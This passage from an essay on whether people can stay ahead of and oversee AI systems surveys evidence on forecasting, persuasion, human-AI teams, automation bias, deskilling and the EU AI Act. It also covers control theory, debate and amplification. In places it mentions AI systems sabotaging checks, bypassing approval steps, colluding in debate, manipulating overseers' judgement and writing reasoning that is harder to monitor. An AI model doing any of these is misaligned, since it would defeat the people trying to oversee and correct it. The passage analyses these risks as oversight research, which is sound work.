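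Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for the experts' misses. The first is that they misjudged a single thing, the general pace of AI from 2022 to 2026, and this error affected their answers to every question about it. In that case, the many misses are weaker evidence of bad judgement than they seem, but a larger panel would have helped very little. The second is that good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust slightly, which works badly in a field where the past is often a poor guide. Forecasts by AI systems have missed in the same direction as people's, so officials can't solve the problem by asking a model instead.

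### Mathematics

In June 2026, AI systems were still behind leading mathematicians at research mathematics. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the top model solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, none of which the models had seen before.

The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The average budget was three hours of computing per problem. If the proofs are correct, the system solved 90 problems that no person or group had solved before. The result compares the system with the whole mathematical profession, which builds on centuries of work. But the comparison is lopsided, because it counts only problems that people had so far failed to solve, and nobody gave mathematicians the same list and a deadline.

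People still contribute to the hardest mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news from other outlets, relayed in November that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Problems. A separate claimed proof of a more general version, by people alone, came out the same day. Other mathematicians have to check both proofs.

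### Open-ended research

In much research, unlike in work on an open mathematical problem, it isn't clear at the start what a solution would look like, and current agents do far worse at this kind of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference. One result got 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

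The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their starting ideas resembled those of the human authors. However, they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas would work. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. Lack of time or money doesn't explain this, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

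Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but stronger models have come out since. The researchers asked twelve colleagues for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. Most correctly expected the papers to fail because they lacked creativity and judgement.

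### Persuasion

Persuasion matters for collective decisions because people make many of them by arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In those on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

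Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After the researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

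The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, and then it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under those limits. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

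The same pattern appeared when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for that charity for years raised them by 6.6 pence. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

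These results count against the ability reading, but that reading is about groups, and each human persuader worked alone. Since the AI's advantage lay in how much it could write, several debaters sharing one conversation might have done better than any of them did alone. That would still have required several experts for every person they wanted to persuade. The experiments also used only text between strangers, so they don't show how AI would compare with a friend or with a politician speaking in person.

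### The objection that task tests miss human intelligence

Some critics think all such contests measure the wrong thing. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, call the comparison a category error, arguing that human intelligence is social, embodied and cumulative. Scientists rely on methods, institutions and a language that earlier generations built, and children learn to think by touching, imitating and sharing attention with others. A test in which one person and one machine each write an essay leaves all of that out. They also say that AI systems learn from a narrow slice of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

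Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are right that many tests use isolated individuals, and the persuasion experiments have this weakness. But the forecasting contests compare AI with groups that discuss and pool their views, and the open problems in mathematics had remained unsolved despite the kind of cumulative work that the two critics describe. Models also acquire much of that accumulated knowledge through training. Contrary to what the critics assume, AI systems do not always work in isolation. In some of the best forecasting systems, according to Hindustan Times, models from different companies investigate parts of a question and debate the answer.

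Another reply is that the lead requirement is about safety, so performance matters, whatever intelligence is. An AI system that breaks into a bank's software does the same harm whether or not it learned as a human child does. The objection still applies to work in which people must decide what to ask and when an answer is good enough. A research community spends years teaching its members to make these judgments, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at them. A six-day project or a list of set questions can't measure how well a community corrects itself over decades.

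### Where human groups still lead

On this evidence, the ability reading has already failed for persuasion by text, at least against the individual experts tested so far. It has very probably failed for a growing range of well-defined mathematical problems. In short-term forecasting, the best human teams are level with the best AI teams, but the ability reading requires them to be better. The ability reading held for open-ended AI research in mid-2026, but the evidence comes from only two papers, and newer models have come out since those they tested.

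For many of the tasks that matter most to governments, nobody knows whether human groups or AI systems do better. An official deciding whether to restrict a model needs a conditional forecast, such as how the restriction would change the chance of a serious cyberattack. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the post and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts the blogger consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they were waiting for a proper measurement.

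Testing whether a policy would cause an outcome is harder still, because nobody can rerun history without the policy. The Institute's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Forecasts over decades take decades to score. Nobody has compared an AI system with a whole ministry or parliament on a decision that involves values as well as facts, and it is unclear how anyone would score such a comparison.

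## Who counts as the human side when people decide with AI

In the contests described so far, people and AI systems mostly worked separately, but officials in ministries and parliaments use AI to search, summarise and draft. Anyone asking whether a ministry is ahead of AI must first decide whether to count the ministry's own AI tools on the human side or the AI side.

Measuring people either with or without AI tools causes problems. People without the tools improve only as fast as they learn and reform their institutions, so they are likely to fall behind on one task after another. If they can use the tools, they can hardly fall behind, because they can always copy a model's answer. But a population that copied every answer would match AI indefinitely without deciding anything, so being "ahead" would have little to do with safety.

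There are good reasons to count AI as part of the human side. Cui and Yasseri describe its role in human groups as ranging from assistive tool to participating member, and they point out that earlier technologies also raised collective intelligence, as the web did by making Wikipedia possible. However, if AI systems can be members, there is no obvious limit on how much of the group they can make up. Nine people and one AI system might count as a human group, but it is much less clear that one person and nine AI systems would.

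### Three cases and a test

Three imaginary cases help to find the boundary of the human side. A town council's AI adviser drafts every planning decision, and the councillors sign whatever it writes. A citizen reads that rents in her city rose by 30% in a year, and asks an AI model to find the official figures, which she could have found herself in an afternoon. A national assembly votes to halve road deaths and leaves every decision about how to do it to an AI system.

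One possible rule counts whoever has the legal authority, but this includes the council, whose members approve every proposal they receive. A rule that excludes everyone who used AI is too strict. It excludes the citizen, even though the model only saved her time and she can open the page it found. A third rule counts whoever sets the goals. This includes the assembly, but choosing the means also involves values. The system could reduce road deaths by lowering speed limits, banning drivers over 70 or tracking every car, and many members who voted for the goal would reject at least one of these.

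A more useful test is whether the decision would have differed if the people had judged differently, and whether they could have known when to overrule the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires human overseers to have control and understanding.

The council fails this test because councillors who never examine the drafts can't tell which ones to reject, even though a "no" vote would stop any of them. The citizen passes because she can read the figures and reject the claim. The assembly passes on its goal, but whether it passes on the means depends on what the system reports and how easily the assembly can reverse the system's choices. Members would hear about a ban on older drivers within days, but might not learn about the tracking for years.

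The test has two weaknesses. An AI adviser can shape the judgement that is supposed to check it, and the persuasion experiments suggest that it could be good at this. Councillors it had persuaded would still appear to be deciding. Ordinary political decisions could also fail the test, since a minister who approves an engineer's bridge may not know when to overrule the engineer. But the minister can ask a second engineer, who will probably make different mistakes, whereas a second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first.

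Despite these problems, the test can resolve the dilemma. AI strengthens the human side only as far as people could catch its mistakes, so a better model does not help people stay ahead if nobody can spot its errors. Researchers can partly measure this ability by comparing how often people correct an AI system when it is wrong with how often they overrule it when it is right.

### What people add to an AI's answer

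Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. If AI counts as part of the human side, the ability reading requires something close to complementarity, because people who add nothing to the AI's answer can at best match it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples.

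The result depended on who was better at the start. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
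| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, people will find it harder to add anything as AI improves, because AI will be better than they are at more and more tasks.

These experiments mostly predate today's models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. It returned in a newer analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the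 researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain.

Combinations of people and AI did better than average in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that this division caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies from the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn. Results were somewhat better in studies where participants found out how their decisions turned out, but the evidence for this difference is tentative.

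*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports one of the clearest successes in combining human and AI judgment. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then passed to people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so relying on people for them raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict.

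This worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of questions, including science problems and detecting deception. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Their best result was a gain of 0.4 points, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

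Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied tasks closer to oversight, such as spotting lies by a model or unsafe plans by an agent. On 3,957 items, groups of three online workers were right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have reached 78%. The actual methods for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone, even when the researchers picked the best method for each setting afterwards. The potential gain is probably smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which models often fail.

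Human review can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy. If people always have the last word on these items, they correct the model on 12.7% and overturn a right answer on 15.5%, so accuracy drops by 2.8 points. Review is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (15.5 divided by 12.7), which may well be the case when the question is whether an agent's plan is safe. Jain and colleagues give two more reasons to keep people involved: human values change, and a capable AI system might deliberately sabotage the checking.

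### Automation bias

People contribute less to a decision when they defer to AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system raised no alarm. It also cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed this bias in their diagnoses.

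*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that expertise gives only partial protection, but its figures can't be used to estimate how often doctors go wrong in a clinic, because the product was simulated and its errors were planted.

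Shi and colleagues found the same problem in oversight tasks. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from the model with short reasons for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions the model got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In this condition, people corrected the model on about 7% of all items and wrongly overruled it on about 11%, so human review would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. The researchers didn't assign people to conditions at random, so part of the difference may have other causes.

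What the assistant shows people affects how accurately they judge. In the DeepMind experiments, evidence without a verdict raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on difficult sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on those the AI had misjudged. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Jain and colleagues therefore call complementarity a "moving target".

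### Deskilling

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine does the work and they no longer practise it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at spotting missing clauses. The essay argues that a more capable system can weaken oversight, because people hand it more work and get less of the practice they need to notice its mistakes.

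The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they started using AI in other examinations. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them.

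A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Inexperienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the rate stayed between 27% and 28%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI use.

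Thirteen doctors are too few to settle the matter. Among the inexperienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors also still did most of the work, steering the instrument and looking at the screen. An AI system that drafts a whole contract or budget takes away far more practice, so the Norwegian result may not carry over to lawyers or town councils. The World Economic Forum essay recommends working regularly without AI, as pilots must fly without autopilot.

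### When everyone consults the same models

People who stay alert and keep their skills can still lose their value as a check if they all rely on the same source. If a council, its opposition and the local newspaper all ask the same AI model about a plan, one mistake by the model can mislead all three.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 test questions that all 37 language models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. Its actual share ranged from 23% to 100%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement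 may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since models that gave the same correct answer would then be marked wrong.

A vote among models adds little because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Still, at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

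People are less likely than a second AI model to share the first model's mistakes. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of unaided people and those of a model was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either was correct would have been right 78% to 79% of the time when choosing between a person and a model, and 75% when choosing between the two models. People were thus a more useful second opinion than another model, even though they were slightly less accurate. They lose some of this advantage once they see the model's answer, which is a reason to have at least some people judge an important decision before they consult AI.

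### Formal and effective oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once these rules apply, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't remove.

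As written, these duties cover both parts of the test, since they demand power as well as understanding. Critics doubt that organisations will achieve the understanding. An organisation's oversight is formally complete once it can prove that it has a reviewer and a stop button, but it is effective only if the reviewer actually prevents harm. The World Economic Forum essay argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so. The same difficulty affects the older General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts important decisions made by machines alone. Regulators have said that a token human review is not enough to comply with it.

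Purely formal oversight can be worse than openly admitting that nobody is checking. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The council that signs every draft is in this position. Everyone may believe that somebody has examined the plan, and if it goes wrong, voters will blame the councillors.

Both critiques favour judging oversight by its results. The World Economic Forum essay calls for a legal requirement that people demonstrate the ability to override the system, and Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the frequency and severity of harm. An authority could test reviewers by inserting known errors into the outputs they check, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with the mammograms, and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

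The essay goes further, with a test of whether the person could still do the job without the AI. This would be too strict as a general rule, because people can sometimes recognise a mistake in work they could not have produced themselves. For example, a reader can notice that a translated novel contradicts itself without knowing the original language. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI assistance should make such checking possible by supplying evidence, tests or small steps that people can verify.

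## Whether a supervisor must be more capable than what it supervises

Under the oversight reading, people may be worse than an AI system at a task as long as they can reliably check, correct and stop it. Some prominent researchers doubt that this can work for long. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told The Spectator that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. This case doesn't reassure him, because the mother can't bear to hear the baby cry and he expects the intelligence gap between people and AI to be far larger. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he told a conference in Las Vegas that people should try to make AI systems care for them as a mother does, because the systems will be too smart to submit to domination.

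Hinton's point rests on a lack of examples, so it shows at most that such control is rare. An older argument from cybernetics seems to show that it is impossible.

### The argument for a superior supervisor

The argument starts from the premise that supervision must keep the results acceptable whatever the system does. The supervisor therefore needs a suitable response to everything the system might do. But a more capable system can do more things than a less capable supervisor has responses for, so the supervisor will eventually face an action it can't answer.

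The claim about responses comes from the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby published in 1956. Variety is the number of different states that something can take. Ashby described regulation as a game in which a source of trouble, here the AI system, moves first. The supervisor sees the move and picks a response, and the two choices together determine the outcome. This small version has four actions, two responses (A and B) and four possible outcomes (w to z):

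| Action by the system | Outcome after response A | Outcome after response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | w | x |
| 2 | x | w |
| 3 | y | z |
| 4 | z | y |

If the supervisor always answers with A, all four outcomes can occur. By switching between A and B, it can get w after actions 1 and 2, and y after actions 3 and 4. No strategy leaves fewer than two possible outcomes. In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, the number of outcomes that remain is at least the number of actions divided by the number of responses. In logarithms, this becomes

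V(outcomes) ≥ V(actions) − V(responses)

where V is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, measured in bits. Four actions are 2 bits and two responses are 1 bit, so at least 1 bit of variety remains in the outcomes. A supervisor who insists on a single outcome needs as many responses as the system has actions.

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) illustrates Ashby's law with a robot that handles four types of screw and needs more variety once it has to handle six. It also presents a broader version of the law, under which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses Ashby's law as part of its argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled. If the broader version were true and a system's complexity grew with its capability, people could not supervise anything much more capable than themselves.

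### Controlling only the outcomes that matter

Supervisors rarely need one exact outcome, however. If w and y are both acceptable in the table, two responses are enough to control all four actions. A town that lets an AI system schedule its buses needs the children to reach school and the costs to stay within the budget. A huge number of timetables would meet both needs, so the town doesn't have to determine where every bus is at every minute. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can control what they care about without directing everything around them.

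The condition that no outcome appears twice in a column is even more important. Suppose the supervisor gains a third response, "stop", which leads to the same harmless outcome whatever the system has done. Ashby's formula for such cases has an extra term:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(actions) − V(responses) − log₂(k)

where k is the number of times an outcome can appear in one column. In the example k is now 4, so the extra term is 2 bits and the lower limit disappears. A household fuse works this way, since it has only one response but protects against thousands of different faults.

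A supervisor that stopped everything would make the system useless, so it has to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. It needs to sort actions into only two classes instead of thousands, but doing so may take a lot of knowledge. Ashby and Roger Conant proved in 1970 that the best possible regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Chin and colleagues take this to mean that the model must capture every feature needed for control, which can be far fewer than the system has.

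The supervisor also needs information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) applies Ashby's work to language models that judge the output of other models. A regulator that sees only results, and not what disturbed them, can at best regulate partially, and a judge that sees only the output is in this position. Supervisors can see more by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

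People can also reduce the system's variety rather than increase their own. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. A heater set never to run at full power has less variety in practice than its design allows. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) measures the variety that a supervisor must cover as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the size of the range of tasks and S is the system's capability, from 0 to 1. With an M of 1,023, a system has at most 10 bits of variety. Cutting M to 63 lowers that maximum to 6 bits without making the system less capable at the remaining tasks.

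Such limits leave a system with fewer options, so it can deal with fewer problems. Chin and colleagues describe a general trade-off of this kind. A delivery company that let its drivers decide everything would help them cope with the unexpected, but would also give them more ways to work against the company.

Mandatory approvals also limit a system by slowing it down. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which adding such steps took away much of the advantage of more intelligent agents. Amdahl's law explains why. Suppose a project takes a human team 100 days of work and 10 days of waiting for approvals. An AI system that works 100 times as fast finishes in 11 days instead of 110, so it is ten times as fast overall. If the approvals take 50 days, the system needs 51 days and the team needs 150, so the system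 is only about three times as fast. Approvals achieve nothing if the system can bypass them, and the paper concedes that they can't stop an agent that does so and acts before anyone can respond.

Supervision also has to keep up with the system over time. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat measuring the temperature once a year would be useless, however powerful the heating. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on a single audit of AI agents that keep producing new behaviour, but presents it as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof. The thirty-day review of new models in the United States would have this weakness if nobody monitored the models after release.

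Ashby's law therefore requires a supervisor to have enough responses for the outcomes that matter, and enough information to choose between them. It doesn't require the supervisor to be more intelligent than the system. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* adds that a supervisor must act quickly and be able to act against the interests of whoever it supervises. The paper argues that this independence has to come from how institutions are built, because professional ethics can't secure it.

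The law also implies a danger on the human side. Humanity has a wide variety of responses because many people and institutions do things differently and fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues argue that this variety shrinks as more decisions pass through a few similar models. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88% of the market for connecting businesses' own software to language models.

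*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses a theorem from computer science to prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. The proof takes any program T and builds a new program that runs T and then does something harmful, so the new program does harm only if T finishes. A perfect harm detector could therefore tell whether any given program will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

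This theorem doesn't support the claim that a supervisor must be more capable than what it supervises, because it applies to supervisors at every level of intelligence. It also concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a supervisor may refuse to run any program it can't show to be safe, just as an engineer can reject a bridge design that is too complicated to check. This may mean rejecting some safe programs.

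### When checking is easier than producing

A weaker supervisor may also succeed because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person who tries dividing by each prime number in order needs 23 divisions to reach 83, the first that works. If an AI system offers the answer 83 × 97, the person can check it with one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. No publicly known method lets today's computers factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a practical amount of time, but a laptop can check a proposed answer almost instantly.

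In other cases, checking an answer is as hard as producing it. Suppose a town asks an AI system how high to build a flood wall. The system recommends three metres and says that the chance of a flood above that height is 1 in 1,000 per year, but the true chance could be 1 in 100. The town could wait to see whether such a flood happens, but the probability of 50 years without one is 95% if the system is right and 61% if the true chance is 1 in 100, so 50 flood-free years would be weak evidence. It would take about 330 such years for the evidence to favour the system's figure by 20 to 1. The town could instead hire hydrologists to redo the calculation, but they would need as much skill as it took to produce the original answer.

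Checking tends to be easy when a short piece of evidence settles the question, such as two factors of a number or a specific mistake someone has pointed out. It is hard when the claim is that a long plan contains no mistakes, or when the results arrive too late. Many of the claims that matter most for safety are hard to check, including the claim that a new model will not do anything dangerous.

### Directing experts who know more

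People have always employed experts who know more than they do. A patient who could never perform an operation still decides whether to have it, and she can ask another surgeon first or go to court afterwards. The delivery company that Chin and colleagues describe leaves the steering to its drivers, but sets limits and offers bonuses to give them reasons to do what it wants. The patient and the company both rely on incentives and outside help, and neither has to be better than the expert at the expert's job.

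These arrangements may work less well for AI systems. A surgeon knows only somewhat more than her patient, works at a human pace, and has a licence and a reputation to lose. A second opinion from an AI model is worth less than one from a surgeon. Human experts also use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions. An employee knows not to embarrass the company without being told, but Chin and colleagues warn that AI systems may lack this kind of knowledge.

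In May 2026, Starbucks Korea held a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people thought its slogan mocked the country's pro-democracy movement, and the company's chief executive lost his job. According to the company's internal investigation, an employee had asked an AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the offensive slogan later without submitting it for approval. The reviewers probably understood the significance of the date far better than the AI tool did, but those who didn't open the attachments couldn't apply that knowledge.

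### Debate between two AI systems

When people can't check an expert's answer themselves, they can ask another expert to argue against it. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, applies this idea to AI. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, developers train AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge decides which side is right. Developers reward the winner, hoping that telling the truth is the best way to win in the long run.

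In the flood wall example, one system would defend the figure of 1 in 1,000 and the other would attack it. The defender might list ten assumptions behind the figure. The attacker picks the one about rainfall, and the defender lists the ten measurements it rests on. The attacker picks one of these, and the councillors look up the original record. If every claim rests on ten others, an argument six levels deep contains a million basic claims, but the councillors have to follow only one path through it. Debate leaves them to judge whether one alleged mistake is real, which is much easier than judging whether there is a mistake anywhere in the argument.

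The idea resembles what computer scientists call an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they differ. She hides the balls behind her back, secretly decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she did. If he couldn't tell the balls apart, he would have to guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. If he answers correctly all 20 times, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, although she can't see the difference herself.

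"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proves a related result. A judge with limited computing power who reads a single argument can settle problems that have short proofs, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. Similarly, in a board game, nobody can check every line of play from a difficult position to see whether White can force a win. But if two perfect players play on from that position, a spectator who knows only the rules can see who wins.

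The guarantee depends on perfect play. If Black plays badly, White may win from a position that Black could have drawn. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites later work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that gives formal guarantees even against much stronger opponents, but only under idealised assumptions. In practice, a debater may suspect that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the false step, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

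Debate has other known weaknesses. The two systems might cooperate against the judge, and some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. The judge must also be able to settle the point at which the debate ends. If the dispute about the flood wall comes down to how the climate will change over the next century, the councillors have no record to look up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally. Nobody contradicted the AI system in their experiments, so a debate might do better, but only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

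### Amplification

Amplification, which is mainly Christiano's idea, is based on the premise that a supervisor should be more capable than the system it supervises. It is meant to keep the supervisor ahead by giving a person many copies of an AI system as assistants. The person begins with a weak system that she can supervise. She splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the system and combines the answers. She and a hundred copies can do more together than she or one copy could alone. Developers then train a new system to answer as the whole team would, but faster. The team oversees this training and, if all goes well, remains more capable than the new system. She then gets copies of the new system as assistants, and the process repeats.

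*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes a process of this kind as a virtuous circle, in which everything the stronger system learns originates in human supervision. If the AI assistants count as part of the human side, that side would advance with every generation of AI even though the person stayed the same. This only helps people stay ahead if the person would notice when her assistants are wrong.

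*Confirmation bias* cites a 2022 experiment that found complementarity, in which people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone, but notes that such benefits depend heavily on the task. The experiment resembles one round of amplification, which needs many rounds in a row. Amplification also needs tasks that people can split up, and a task that depends on a single insight may not split into useful parts.

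Small errors can also add up. If a question has 100 parts and the copies answer each part correctly 99% of the time, they get all 100 right only 37% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three copies on each part would raise this to 97% if their errors were independent, but copies share so many errors that the real improvement would probably be much smaller.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a study in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on answers from a weak one. The strong model outperformed its supervisor, but with simple training methods it didn't reach its full ability. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* calls this "teaching" rather than "guarding". A teacher only has to point a capable student in the right direction, whereas a guard has to deal with everything a prisoner might try. A weaker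 supervisor may therefore succeed during training but still fail to stop a system that works against it.

### Measuring oversight between unequal systems
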